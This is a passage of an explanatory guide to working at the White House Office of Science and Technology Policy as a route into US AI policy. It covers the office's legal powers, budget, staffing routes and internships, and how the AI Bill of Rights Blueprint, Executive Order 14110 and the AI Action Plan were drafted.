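# Working at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy as a route into US AI policy

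## What OSTP is and what power it has over AI policy

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) is a small office that advises the US president on science and technology and coordinates federal agencies' work in those fields. It is part of the Executive Office of the President (EOP), the group of offices that serve the president directly and that most people call "the White House". OSTP staff wrote or helped carry out the main White House policies on artificial intelligence (AI) from 2022 to 2025, including the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* under President Biden and the *AI Action Plan* under President Trump. This makes OSTP an obvious place to look for work on US AI policy, whether in a permanent job, on loan from another employer, or as a fellow or intern.

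Few staff in the Executive Office of the President work in the West Wing. Dean Ball, OSTP's senior policy adviser on AI for part of 2025, explains in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that most work in two nearby office buildings, and that outsiders who exchange a text message with any of them will tell colleagues they spoke with "The White House". A good deal of an OSTP employee's influence comes from that habit, and much less comes from law.

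### The 1976 act and the director

Until 1976, presidents took scientific advice from boards and committees that they could create and dissolve as they liked. Congress intervened after President Nixon abolished the White House's science advisory structure, according to *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (Blevins 2023), an overview for the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. The National Science and Technology Policy, Organization, and Priorities Act of 1976 created OSTP and the post of its director.

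Under the act, now in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, the director's main function is to advise, from inside the EOP, on the scientific and technical side of issues that need attention at the highest levels of government. The director must also advise the president on the science involved in areas such as the economy, health and national security, and help the president lead and coordinate federal research programmes. Other duties are to judge the scale, quality and effectiveness of federal research and to help the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the president's budget, review research spending each year. All of these are duties to advise, assess or assist. The director's access to information also depends partly on agencies' willingness to share it, because a later section of Title 42 allows them to provide whatever the director thinks necessary but does not require them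 to.

The president nominates the director and up to four associate directors, all of whom need Senate confirmation, and may make one of the associate directors the US Chief Technology Officer. President Obama created the Chief Technology Officer post in 2009, according to *Office of Science and Technology Policy*, a page by the American Institute of Physics (AIP); Congress wrote it into the act in 2017. Presidents often leave associate directorships empty. Clinton and Obama filled all four, George W. Bush two, and Trump one in his first term. Blevins found that in February 2023 Biden had filled none, and officials who needed no Senate vote ran the office's six policy teams. AI belonged to the Chief Technology Officer's team, but the Chief Technology Officer post was vacant at the time.

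Some presidents also appoint the director an Assistant to the President. This title may bring more status and better access, but the Senate doesn't vote on it and Congress cannot require a president to grant it. Directors under George H. W. Bush, Clinton and Obama held the title, while those under George W. Bush and in Trump's first term did not. Michael Kratsios, whom the Senate confirmed as director by 74 votes to 25 in March 2025, also holds it, according to *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing for a hearing at which he was the witness.

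An Assistant to the President can give the president confidential advice, but OSTP's staff have less privacy. Ball notes that the office is legally an agency, so anyone may request its staff's official unclassified messages under the Freedom of Information Act.

### What the office can and cannot do

OSTP runs no programmes, awards no grants, and issues no licences or binding regulations. Ball writes that most White House offices, other than OMB and the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), have "no shalls at their disposal, only shoulds". This is slightly too strong for OSTP, because Congress has given it some mandates on research security. In a defence act of December 2019, Congress told the director to issue guidance to the larger science agencies on protecting research from foreign interference, and in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 it told OSTP to write uniform research security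 policies and oversee how agencies apply them. Ball's description does fit OSTP's position on AI companies and on the regulators and armed forces that deal with AI, since these mandates concern only the agencies that fund research and give OSTP no authority over the others.

OSTP can call a meeting and expect agencies to come. The White House gets agencies to agree on a policy through rounds of meetings and written comment, which officials call the interagency process. The process ends with clearance, the formal agreement of the offices concerned that a text may go out. OSTP cannot publish a strategy until other offices have agreed to it. Other agencies also need OSTP's agreement to texts in its field, even the remarks of a State Department official travelling abroad, so OSTP can change the wording of many texts despite being a small office.

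The permanent body for this is the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which President Clinton set up by executive order in 1993. It is formally a cabinet-level council chaired by the president, but Blevins reports that the president and cabinet members rarely attend its meetings, and that OSTP staff do its work with agency officials in committees, subcommittees and working groups. OSTP staff chair or co-chair most of these groups, which lets them shape the agenda and the drafts. The council has no appropriation, so participating agencies cover its running costs, which were about $18 million in fiscal 2018.

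Some experts thought the council had too little authority over agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The President's Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2013). In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, was still urging OSTP to make better use of the council's committees and to track agencies' progress on shared goals.

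When OSTP's work carries authority, that authority usually comes from the president's signature. OSTP staff may draft an executive order, which is a written directive from the president to the executive branch, but they cannot issue one. An order draws on powers the president already has under the Constitution or existing law, and it cannot provide money that Congress has not appropriated. A later president can revoke it, as Biden did in January 2021 with Trump's order establishing a council of outside science advisers.

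Trump's AI order of February 2019, whose text appears in the notes to Title 42, is a useful specimen because it assigned work to several White House offices at once:

- The NSTC's Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence coordinated the whole initiative, and its co-chairs decided which agencies had to carry it out.
- The director of OMB had 180 days to send all agencies a memorandum on regulating AI, in coordination with the OSTP director and two other White House officials.
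- The national security adviser had 120 days to produce a plan for protecting the US lead in AI, again in coordination with the OSTP director.

OSTP's director had a role in both documents but didn't have the final say over either. The order's standard closing provisions left agencies' legal authority and OMB's budget functions unchanged, and gave nobody a right to enforce the order in court.

### Setting research priorities with OMB

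OSTP's most regular influence on what agencies do runs through the budget. Blevins divides the yearly process into four steps.

1. OSTP asks agencies what their research priorities should be, and then writes a joint memorandum with OMB that sets out the administration's own. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, Vought and Kratsios (2025), the directors of the two offices, sent agency heads *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities* in September 2025. It has five priorities, meant to keep the country ahead in technologies that include AI and quantum information science, according to a summary on the government site Manufacturing.gov, under *Office of Science and Technology Policy*.
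2. Agencies prepare their budget proposals. OSTP advises them as they go, and gives most attention to agencies with large research budgets and to programmes that several agencies share. The finished proposals go to OMB, and OSTP does not review them first.
3. Agencies negotiate with OMB. OSTP helps OMB check the proposals against the administration's priorities, takes part when OMB's budget examiners present them to their director, and gives agencies its own comments.
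4. The president, the OMB director and the cabinet make the final choices. OSTP advises on the quality of the proposals and on how well they match the president's priorities.

OSTP thus helps write the priority list at the start of the process and is one of several advisers by the end. The 2027 budget request gives some idea of what a place on that list can be worth. The administration asked Congress to cut the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement and standards agency, from $1,847 million to $854 million, according to the House Science Committee. (About two-thirds of that drop comes from one-off projects that Congress had added for 2026.) Within the smaller total, AI funding would rise from $56 million to $73 million, with nearly all of the increase going to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI models. These figures are consistent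 with the memorandum, but it's unclear how much OSTP's advice influenced them, since OMB and the president may have wanted the same thing.

### Beside the NSC staff and OMB

An OSTP employee working on AI most often meets, as partners or rivals, the two offices that Ball exempts from his remark about "shoulds". The White House (2026) describes the functions and size of each in its budget appendix for fiscal 2027. Staff numbers are in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one full-time employee's work for a year.

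| | OSTP | NSC staff | OMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main function | Advice on science and technology; coordination of federal research | Advice on joining up domestic, foreign and military policy in national security | Preparing the president's budget; overseeing agencies' spending, management and regulations |
| Request for 2027 | $7.965 million | $14.157 million | $146.147 million |
| FTEs planned for 2027 | 33 | 55 | 645 |

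OMB has more leverage over agencies than OSTP does because OMB staff examine every agency's budget request, apportion the money that Congress appropriates, and review draft regulations through the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs. An agency can ignore a suggestion from OSTP with little consequence, but it needs OMB's cooperation every year.

The NSC staff are a less obvious case, because their formal function is also to advise. Their advantage probably comes from their subject matter. When an AI question becomes a matter of national security, the national security adviser tends to lead on it, as in the 2019 order. Under the 1976 act, the OSTP director advises the NSC on such matters at the council's request. OSTP has had its own national security team under both parties, so the two staffs' work overlaps, but the law does not give them equal standing.

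Nothing in the act makes OSTP the lead office on AI, and for much of 2026 it was not. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* reported that Susie Wiles, then chief of staff, ran AI policy across the departments for eight months. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on AI under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Its job includes reaching out to AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and religious groups (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026), which OSTP might otherwise have done. Clayton still had the AI brief in late November, when *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that he would take on the cyber office as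 well. Kratsios remained director of OSTP throughout, and the office kept its statutory duties.

### Money and borrowed staff

Congress gave OSTP $7.965 million for fiscal 2026, the same amount as in 2023, so its budget has shrunk after inflation. The administration requested that amount again for 2027, with 33 full-time-equivalent staff in both 2026 and 2027.

About $7 million of OSTP's appropriation goes on pay and benefits, or roughly $200,000 a person. Ten more employees would cost around $2 million, a quarter of the appropriation. The office has to cover health, energy, space, quantum computing and research security as well as AI, and provide chairs for most of the NSTC's committees, which is more than its 33 people can do. Congress foresaw this problem in 1976, and the act tells the director to use the staff and facilities of other organisations, with their consent, "to the fullest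 extent possible".

The result is an office in which colleagues at neighbouring desks may have quite different employers:

- A political appointee is someone whom an administration chooses to serve it, and who normally leaves when it ends or earlier.
- Career staff are civil servants who win their posts on merit and can stay from one president to the next.
- A detailee is a federal employee on loan from another agency, who keeps the same grade, pay and permanent employer.
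- An IPA assignee comes on temporary loan from a university, a nonprofit, or a state or local government under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, and OSTP, the home institution or both may pay the salary.
- A fellow is a scientist, engineer or newcomer to policy who serves for a fixed term, usually a year at first, often on a salary from a scientific society or foundation.
- An intern is usually a student or recent graduate who works in the office for a few months.

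The FTE count excludes detailees, fellows and anyone else paid by another organisation, so it is a poor guide to how many people work at OSTP. According to Blevins, detailees, IPA assignees and fellows made up more than half of the staff from Clinton's presidency to Trump's first term, and about two-thirds under Clinton and Obama. OSTP also draws on the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a research centre funded by the National Science Foundation that had about 40 full-time employees in 2022.

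Some in the scientific community would prefer OSTP to have a larger career staff, like OMB's, because people on one-year loans take their knowledge of how the government works with them when they leave. OSTP could not afford this on its present budget.

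## Ways in: staff jobs, details, fellowships and internships

Of the 71 people who worked at OSTP in February 2020, 43 (about 61%) had come on loan or on a fellowship. Nearly half the office, 34 people, were federal employees on detail. Another five were fellows and four were IPA assignees. The rest were 21 career staff, four political staff and three consultants, two of them unpaid. OSTP gave this breakdown to the Congressional Research Service, which published it in *The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy* (Blevins and Roan, 2023).

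These proportions can change quickly. Biden's OSTP published a list of 136 staff in October 2022, when its own budget paid for between 26 and 42 full-time equivalents. In Statecraft's interview *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, Dean Ball, the former AI adviser, guessed that Trump's OSTP had "25 or 30" people when he left in August 2025. The Office of Government Ethics counted 21 full-time employees at OSTP in its *Ethics Program Inspection Report* (2025). If both figures are about right, only a handful of people were on loan that summer, far fewer than in 2020. Ball expected the office to grow again.

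The ethics report also counts 128 confidential financial disclosure reports due from OSTP, but this is not a headcount. The inspection covered January 2024 to July 2025, which includes the last year of Biden's much larger office. The inspectors had only 30 such reports to examine for 2025.

### Details from other agencies

A detail is open only to people who already work for the federal government. In April 2025 OSTP advertised details at three levels: *Policy Assistant (Detail Opportunity) Job in Washington, DC* (2025), *Policy Advisor (Detail Opportunity)* (2025) and *Assistant Director (Detail Opportunity)* (2025). The grades below are on the General Schedule (GS), the 15-grade pay scale for most white-collar civil servants.

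| | Policy Assistant | Policy Advisor | Assistant Director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade | GS-9 or 11 | GS-12 or 13 | GS-14 or 15 |
| Salary range | $69,923 to $109,975 | $101,401 to $156,755 | $142,488 to $195,200 |
| Main work | Calendars, meetings and correspondence for OSTP's leaders; research and draft memos | Policy papers and briefing memos in one field; winning commitments from agencies and outside groups | Setting priorities for one field; advising the director; building agreement among senior officials |
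| Fields | AI, broadband and spectrum, digital assets, bringing technologists into government | 16 fields, without AI | The same 16 fields |

The Policy Advisor notice lists 16 fields, including semiconductors, quantum information science, biosecurity, research security, energy and oceans, but not AI. Of the three notices, only the one for the most junior job mentions AI.

All three details were full time and were to last at least six months. They were "non-reimbursable", so the home agency keeps paying the salary and OSTP doesn't pay it back. OSTP offered no relocation money, and the two senior notices ruled out telework. Applicants must already hold the advertised grade, so a detail is not a way to get promoted.

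The applicant's supervisor has to agree, and the home agency then signs a memorandum with OSTP. This may be the hardest condition to meet. As Blevins and Roan point out, an agency loses the work of anyone it lends, and may be especially unwilling to lend senior people. Someone interested in a detail would do well to raise it with their manager before a notice appears, since these notices stayed open for only about four weeks.

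The Policy Advisor and Assistant Director posts require a Top Secret security clearance, which is official permission to see classified information after a background investigation. All three require US citizenship or nationality, a favourable security decision and drug tests, both before starting and at random afterwards. The usual questionnaire for a background investigation is Standard Form 86. In the Biden years OSTP warned prospective interns, who had to fill in the same form, that several kinds of answer could affect their eligibility:

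- connections to foreign governments
- a criminal history
- debts or unpaid taxes
- past drug use, including marijuana in states where it is legal

Candidates applied by emailing OSTP a résumé and an SF-50, the form that records a federal employee's grade and status. According to the Policy Assistant notice, OSTP reads no more than five pages, wants the dates and weekly hours of every job, and may reject a résumé that copies the notice's wording without adding the applicant's own experience. Staff first check that applicants meet the minimum requirements, which include a year of relevant experience at a level comparable to the next lower grade. They then assess those who qualify and may interview the best.

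### Political appointments and career posts

People outside government can join OSTP's payroll as political appointees or career staff. Appointments are few, and some are filled without open competition. Ball said in a Lawfare interview that he was asked to join.

The Presidential Personnel Office, which handles a president's political appointments, interviews candidates. Ball declined to repeat its questions to Statecraft in any detail, but he said the interviewers wanted to know whether he was loyal to the president and would faithfully carry out the president's agenda, which he said every administration asks. They also tested whether he could work out what position the president would take on an issue he and the president had never discussed, and argue convincingly for it. His example was common-law liability in AI, meaning who pays under judge-made law when an AI system causes harm.

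Ball passed this interview and admired the thinking behind it, so his account is little help in judging how often candidates fail or why. It does suggest that technical knowledge isn't enough and that candidates should study the president's record as well as the subject. Past work for the other party, or even a donation to it, can rule someone out before the interview, according to *AI policy in the US government*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours.

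OSTP pays appointees from its appropriation, and they have no fixed term. New arrivals get an ethics briefing on their first day. Ball writes in Hyperdimensional that he learned at his that he would have to fill in a three-page form for every event he wanted to attend.

Career posts last longest and are probably the hardest to plan for. Federal agencies usually advertise them on USAJOBS, the government's job site, and the minimum requirements are similar to those for a detail, except that applicants don't need a current federal job. But OSTP has so few people on its own payroll that a post will often open only when somebody leaves.

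### Assignments from universities and nonprofits

An IPA assignment suits someone who wants to keep a job outside the federal government and return to it. Universities, state, local and tribal governments, and federally funded research centres can send people. A nonprofit qualifies if one of its principal functions is to provide professional advice, research, education or similar services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. Blevins and Roan note that this definition excludes commercial companies, so an engineer at an AI company cannot come to OSTP this way while staying on the company's staff.

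An assignment requires OSTP and the applicant's home institution to agree, including on who pays the salary, so the applicant has to persuade both. An assignee can lead a project, hand out work and set deadlines, but cannot give federal employees annual performance ratings or discipline them.

Academics have also come on sabbatical. Sara Brenner, a physician and scientist whom Williams interviewed in *Inside the OSTP*, temporarily left a post at SUNY Polytechnic Institute to be a senior policy adviser at OSTP in Trump's first term.

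### Fellowships

Several well-known fellowships place scientists and technologists in the federal government, but none of those below advertised OSTP as a current host in 2026. Applicants can ask whether a placement there is possible, but should apply only if they would be content at a different agency.

The largest fellowship is the Science & Technology Policy Fellowship of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). It takes US citizens with a doctorate in a natural or social science, or with a master's in engineering and three years in industry, according to an older 80,000 Hours guide. Fellows serve for a year, sometimes two. Applicants write a policy memo and present it in a video interview, and those who get far enough meet possible host offices in Washington. AAAS and the host must both agree to any match.

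The programme has shrunk. The older guide put it at nearly 300 fellows a year, while AAAS's *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2025) reports a class of 148, of whom 102 went to the executive branch. AAAS's *STPF Program Managers* lists the agencies each staff member handles for 2026–27, which include the National Science Foundation, the Department of Energy and the State Department, but not OSTP. This is good evidence that OSTP is not a regular host this year, though AAAS may still arrange an individual placement.

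The Horizon Fellowship is more directly about AI. It comes from the Horizon Institute, a nonprofit that trains people in emerging technology for policy work and pays them while they do it. Horizon includes the White House among its past placements in a July 2026 notice, but doesn't give the office or the year. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) sets out the terms for the 2027 class:

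- Fellows, who typically have a doctorate or at least three years of relevant work, receive $130,000 for a year. Senior fellows, who typically have 12 years or more, receive at least $190,000. Both may be able to renew for a second term.
- Junior fellows receive a base salary of $78,000 and serve for six months, but they can go only to think tanks. Horizon is therefore no use to a recent graduate as a direct way into OSTP.
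- Applicants answer written questions, then go through interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test.
- Those selected train remotely and part time from January to March, look for a host in April and May, and usually start in the summer.

Horizon requires only that fellows be eligible to work in the United States, but most federal posts require citizenship, so the executive branch track is open to fewer people than the programme as a whole. Applications for the 2027 class closed on 30 August 2026.

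In 2026, Horizon also recruited for the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, a faster programme aimed at people with government or policy experience. Opportunity Desk, a website that lists fellowships, described it as full-time work on AI security in executive branch offices, starting as soon as possible. The application deadline was 22 July.

Three other programmes have names or histories that suggest a closer tie to OSTP than they offer:

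- OSTP founded the Presidential Innovation Fellows in 2012, according to the programme's *Common questions*, but the General Services Administration, which provides services to other agencies, now runs it. That agency hires the fellows and details them elsewhere for a year. The 2026 class has 17 people at ten agencies, whose job is to develop technology projects, as Nextgov's *GSA announces latest cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows* (2026) reported.
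- The White House Fellows programme is a general scheme for developing leaders. Its current year runs from September 2026 to August 2027. OPM, the federal personnel agency, says applicants must be citizens who have finished an undergraduate degree. Civilian federal employees cannot apply, so someone who qualifies for a detail is shut out of this route.
- The Science and Technology Policy Institute, the research centre that OSTP draws on for analysis, has a two-year fellowship for people who have recently finished a bachelor's or master's degree. Its *Science Policy Fellowship* page says they do research for leaders at OSTP and at other agencies, such as the National Institutes of Health. They work for the institute, not in the White House. The page shows a deadline of 6 January 2025, so applicants should check whether the institute is still recruiting.

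For a recent graduate, the institute's fellowship may still be the best of these, because it has the most explicit link to OSTP's work and doesn't require a doctorate or years of experience.

### The dispute over outside funding

When an outside organisation pays someone's salary at OSTP, people may ask what it gets in return, and this became a public dispute in 2022. Politico reported that Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had helped fund the salaries of more than two dozen Biden administration officials through the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit. According to Blevins and Roan, at least two had worked at OSTP as IPA assignees from the federation, and one of them was chief of staff for six weeks. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, argued that these staff could shape policy in areas where Schmidt had a financial interest.

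According to press accounts and a whistleblower complaint, OSTP's own lawyers had flagged possible conflicts of interest over the course of a year, and Eric Lander, then the director, bullied them for it. Lander resigned in February 2022, though most news reports attributed this to his treatment of staff generally.

Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, denied exercising undue influence. It said that it and 20 other organisations or initiatives had paid into a fund at the federation for fellowships across the government. It called OSTP "chronically underfunded" and pointed to the office's long history of bringing in technical experts. It also cited the 1976 act's provision on using other organisations' staff, which covers private as well as public organisations.

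The act clearly supports Schmidt Futures' claim that OSTP may borrow people from private organisations, but the wording Schmidt Futures cited doesn't cover what should happen when a donor has a financial stake in the borrowed person's work. The IPA rules leave a similar gap, since a company cannot send its own employee but a nonprofit that takes money from industry may be able to. Blevins and Roan suggest that Congress could examine whether the rules deal with this properly, or could bar IPA assignees from making policy, though they add that a bar might make it harder for OSTP to recruit the experts it needs.

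Horizon has faced much the same complaint. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, who called it a conflict of interest for the AI industry to place staff in Congress who might write AI laws. Horizon has defended its programme. A fellow who goes to OSTP with outside funding should expect similar questions and find out who the original donors are before accepting.

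Conflicts can also go unnoticed because disclosure reports are late. New staff who have to file a report must do so within 30 days of appointment. The Office of Government Ethics looked at 25 reports that new OSTP staff had filed in 2024 and found that eight were late. OSTP had left three of them uncollected for between nine and 13 months, and two of the people concerned turned out to have conflicts with their duties that OSTP should have addressed. All 15 new staff in 2025 filed on time, and the inspectors found no unaddressed conflicts in that year's reports, so they closed the matter. The inspectors do not name the two people's employers or funders, so the finding is evidence of slow paperwork and doesn't settle the argument about donors.

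### Internships

OSTP takes interns three times a year, in spring, summer and autumn. The office's current page, *The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Internship Program*, lists two tracks. Policy interns work with the policy divisions or the communications team, and may be studying any subject. Legal interns must be law students, and work under the general counsel on matters such as ethics, appropriations, government contracts and the disclosure of information. A law student can apply for both tracks but must send a separate application for each.

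Applicants must be US citizens, not permanent residents, and must be enrolled at least half time at an accredited college or university during the internship. The 2025 *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Internship Application Guidance* allows a gap of up to five months between courses, so someone who graduates in May can intern that summer if they can prove that they will start another degree in the autumn.

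Interns work on site in the White House complex and cannot telework. The 2025 guidance asks for at least ten weeks of full-time work in summer and at least 16 hours a week in the other terms, with preference for people who can manage 30 or more. An application is a single emailed PDF containing:

- a cover letter of one page, covering the applicant's interest in OSTP and preferred topics
- a résumé of one page
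- a writing sample of two to ten pages, on any topic
- a transcript, which can be unofficial
- contact details for at least three references

The internships were unpaid in 2025, apart from a possible subsidy for public transport. Neither the 2026 page nor the Engineering Biology Research Consortium's February 2026 notice, *Internship at The White House Office of Science and Technology*, mentions pay, so it is safer to assume the posts are still unpaid unless OSTP says otherwise. For spring 2025, the Biden administration had offered full-time interns $7,500 and part-time interns $3,750 for about ten weeks. Students can seek a grant or housing help from their university or a nonprofit, but OSTP's lawyers must approve any outside income or support in advance.

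The 2026 deadlines were 28 February for summer, 14 June for autumn and 20 September for spring 2027, and all three have passed. The summer deadline moved from 30 April in 2025 to 28 February in 2026, so students who want a place in summer 2027 should start checking OSTP's page in January.

Interns in the White House Internship Program work in the White House Office, another part of the EOP. The program has its own application, so a student who applies only to that program has not applied to OSTP.

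## What the AI work consists of: three policies and how they were made

OSTP's staff took the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* and the *AI Action Plan* from first draft to launch. They had a smaller part in Biden's executive order of October 2023, which assigned most of the largest tasks to other offices and agencies.

### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

OSTP published the Blueprint on 4 October 2022. Three of its officials, Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer (2022), in *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, introduced it as a guide to designing and using automated systems in ways that protect the public's rights. Its 73 pages set out five principles:

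- Automated systems should be safe and effective.
- They should not discriminate by race, colour, ethnicity or sex.
- People should have protection from abusive data practices and unchecked surveillance.
- People should know when a system is in use and understand how it makes decisions that affect them.
- People should be able to opt out and, where appropriate, deal with a human being instead.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who advised OSTP while it wrote the document, described the drafting in *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (Hendrix, 2022). The team worked from a plan that Alondra Nelson, a deputy director of OSTP, had set out in an October 2021 op-ed. It met companies, campaigners and a group of high school students, and held public events on subjects such as health and criminal justice. It also asked for written comments on biometric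 technologies such as facial recognition, and commissioned the Science and Technology Policy Institute to analyse the replies.

Venkatasubramanian said the team then needed time to make sure that other agencies were comfortable with the text and to learn which of them had authority over what. In the case of hiring software, for example, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission can act against an employer that uses a discriminatory program but not against the company that sells it, while an office in the Labor Department can issue guidelines for any company with federal contracts. The team tried out its draft advice on agencies that were working on such problems. OSTP staff could talk to regulators like the Federal Trade Commission only with lawyers present.

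The drafters chose not to define AI. Venkatasubramanian argued that companies and agencies stretch or shrink the term to suit themselves, so a simple statistical model is called AI when someone wants to sell it but not when someone asks difficult questions about it. The Blueprint instead applies to automated systems that affect people's rights, opportunities or access to services. This also meant the text would not go out of date as quickly as the technology.

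The Blueprint was not binding. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *About This Document* calls it a white paper and says that it "does not constitute U.S. government policy" and doesn't limit any lawful activity by law enforcement or intelligence agencies. Reporters at WIRED and Protocol criticised it for being non-binding and lacking specific recommendations for rules. A law firm's note in the National Law Review welcomed it but called it "ultimately toothless". Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, who supported the approach, told Hendrix that it was probably a mistake to call an advisory document a bill of rights. He also thought it left a worrying gap on law enforcement.

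Venkatasubramanian accepted that the Blueprint had no legal force, but replied that OSTP cannot make laws or regulations, that waiting for a statute might have produced nothing, and that agencies, states and campaigners could now take up the principles. Engler added that many organisations had published AI principles, but that a detailed statement from the White House carried different weight. These are good answers to the charge that OSTP should have written rules, but they don't help much with the complaint about the title, which the drafters had themselves discussed.

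Part of the Blueprint did become binding a year later. In his 2023 order, Biden told OMB to draw on it in setting minimum safeguards for agencies' use of AI that affects people's rights or safety. These include testing for discrimination, telling people that AI is in use, and offering human review of adverse decisions. This is the clearest case of an OSTP white paper becoming a requirement, though it applied to agencies and not to private companies in general.

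### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, on 30 October 2023. Its best-known provision made developers report to the Commerce Department on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The order could bind companies only through existing law, so this provision used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial production for national defence. OSTP had no role in the reporting requirement.

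Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff for policy, coordinated the White House's work on the order. The order, which is on the government's document site GovInfo, made whoever held his post chair of a new White House AI Council and listed OSTP's director among the 28 other members. The table shows who led five of the order's main tasks and the status of each when Trump revoked the order.

| Task | Who led it | OSTP's part | Position in January 2025 |
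|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for agencies' own use of AI | OMB | Coordinating with OMB on the text; vice chair of the council of agencies | Issued in March 2024 |
| Framework for screening synthetic DNA orders | OSTP | Writing it | Issued in April 2024 |
| AI and Technology Talent Task Force | Deputy chief of staff for policy | Helping to convene it; setting hiring priorities with OMB | Reported in April 2024 |
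| National security memorandum on AI | National security adviser and deputy chief of staff for policy | None named | Signed in October 2024 |
| Reports from developers of the largest models | Commerce Department | None named | Rule proposed but never final |

The DNA framework was the most substantial job Biden's order gave to OSTP alone. Laboratories buy made-to-order DNA from specialist companies, and someone could buy the sequences needed to build a dangerous pathogen. The order expressed concern that AI would make such misuse more likely. OSTP had 180 days to set criteria for identifying dangerous sequences and methods for checking customers and their purchases, and it had to consult at least eight departments and intelligence officials.

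OSTP could only encourage DNA companies to follow the framework. The order relied on research funding to enforce it, requiring agencies that fund life sciences to make their grant holders buy from companies that complied. This requirement was due to start in April 2025, but Trump revoked the order that January. In May 2025 a new order directed OSTP to revise or replace the framework, so the office kept responsibility for the subject under the new president.

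The talent task force had the simpler aim of getting more AI specialists into government quickly. The Executive Office of the President's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024) reports that agencies hired more than 150 people for AI and related jobs in the order's first five months. The task force opened a single website for applicants and supported job fairs, and the federal personnel agency let other agencies skip some of the usual steps in ranking candidates. OSTP was one of several offices behind this, and it's hard to say how many of these hires agencies would have made anyway.

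OSTP also did AI work that the order had not assigned. In June 2024 it held a conference on using AI for public purposes such as health and weather forecasting. Arati Prabhakar, then the director, said in *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director* (Hendrix, 2024) that the administration had made a start on managing AI's risks and that the conference was about the benefits. She described testing advanced models as "homework" that the president had given to the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Someone who wanted to work directly on model safety in 2024 would have been closer to it there than at OSTP.

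Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This ended its instructions to agencies but could not undo the reports and hiring already completed. In April 2025, OMB replaced its rules on agencies' use of AI, and the new version kept each agency's chief AI officer and minimum safeguards for high-impact uses.

### The AI Action Plan

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January in Executive Order 14148, which cancelled a long list of Biden's orders. Executive Order 14179 of 23 January commissioned the action plan and gave officials 180 days to write it. It also told them to review what agencies had done under Biden's order, which may be why Dean Ball told Statecraft that a single order, signed in the first day or two of the administration, both rescinded Biden's order and asked for the plan. The 180 days ended on 22 July, and Trump launched the plan on 23 July.

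The January order gave the job jointly to the president's science adviser, the special adviser for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser. OSTP led the drafting, and Ball did most of the writing. He says in Hyperdimensional that he finished a first draft in about his first two weeks. He could work so fast because he had done most of the research before he joined. The government had asked for public comments and received just over 10,000. Ball told Statecraft that many were very helpful, and that he learned a good deal about power for data centres from some of the specific proposals. He considered a section on agriculture after dairy farmers and others wrote in, but dropped it because he was not confident enough about what to recommend.

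By late April the draft was about three-quarters the same as the final version. Getting agencies to agree on it took the next two and a half months. Ball thought that sending the whole draft around the government would lead to leaks, delays and comments from officials on subjects outside their field, so he divided it by objective. Each agency received only the objectives that included a recommendation concerning it, which meant that 20 to 40 small reviews ran at once. The Commerce Department saw nearly everything because the draft mentioned it so often. Offices within the White House received the full text about a month before the launch.

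Ball tried to reach agreement on the main points before any formal meeting. He visited agencies in person, explained the proposals to their leaders, and worked out what each official wanted and where agencies' aims would clash. He also used AI models to simulate agencies' objections so he could prepare answers. In his account, people at a good meeting confirm what they have already accepted and spend their time on the details of implementation. He admits that his first meeting was a disaster and that a more experienced West Wing colleague rescued it.

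Officials say that whoever is in charge of the text "holds the pen", and Ball thinks much of OSTP's power came from this role. The drafter will find it very hard to refuse a change that every agency wants. But if one agency wants stronger wording and another wants the sentence removed, the drafter cannot satisfy both and has to pick a side or write a compromise. Disagreement among agencies therefore gives the drafter more freedom to choose. Ball's decision to split up the text probably added to this freedom, since few people outside the White House could see how the parts fitted together.

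This power has limits. An agency that dislikes the result can refuse to clear it, and a cabinet secretary can take the argument to more senior people in the White House. Officials can also classify a discussion to keep others out, according to Ball, so a drafter without the right security clearance may miss the meeting.

Agencies received the whole plan only at the last minute, but Ball asked them to clear only their own parts. The president, the vice president and five cabinet secretaries spoke at the launch. Trump also signed three executive orders there, on data centre permits, exports of American AI and ideological bias in the models that agencies buy. Ball also led the drafting of these orders, which went through the ordinary interagency process because they contained instructions. The plan has more than 90 recommendations, which agencies can carry out under their existing powers and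 budgets but are not required to.

Critics made several objections to it:

- **It favoured industry.** A coalition of labour, consumer and environmental groups published a rival "People's AI Action Plan", which accused the administration of letting technology and oil companies write the rules. Ball had expected the press to call the plan reckless, and was surprised by how well it went down. His account of the public comments shows that he read views from outside the industry, though the choice of which to use was his.
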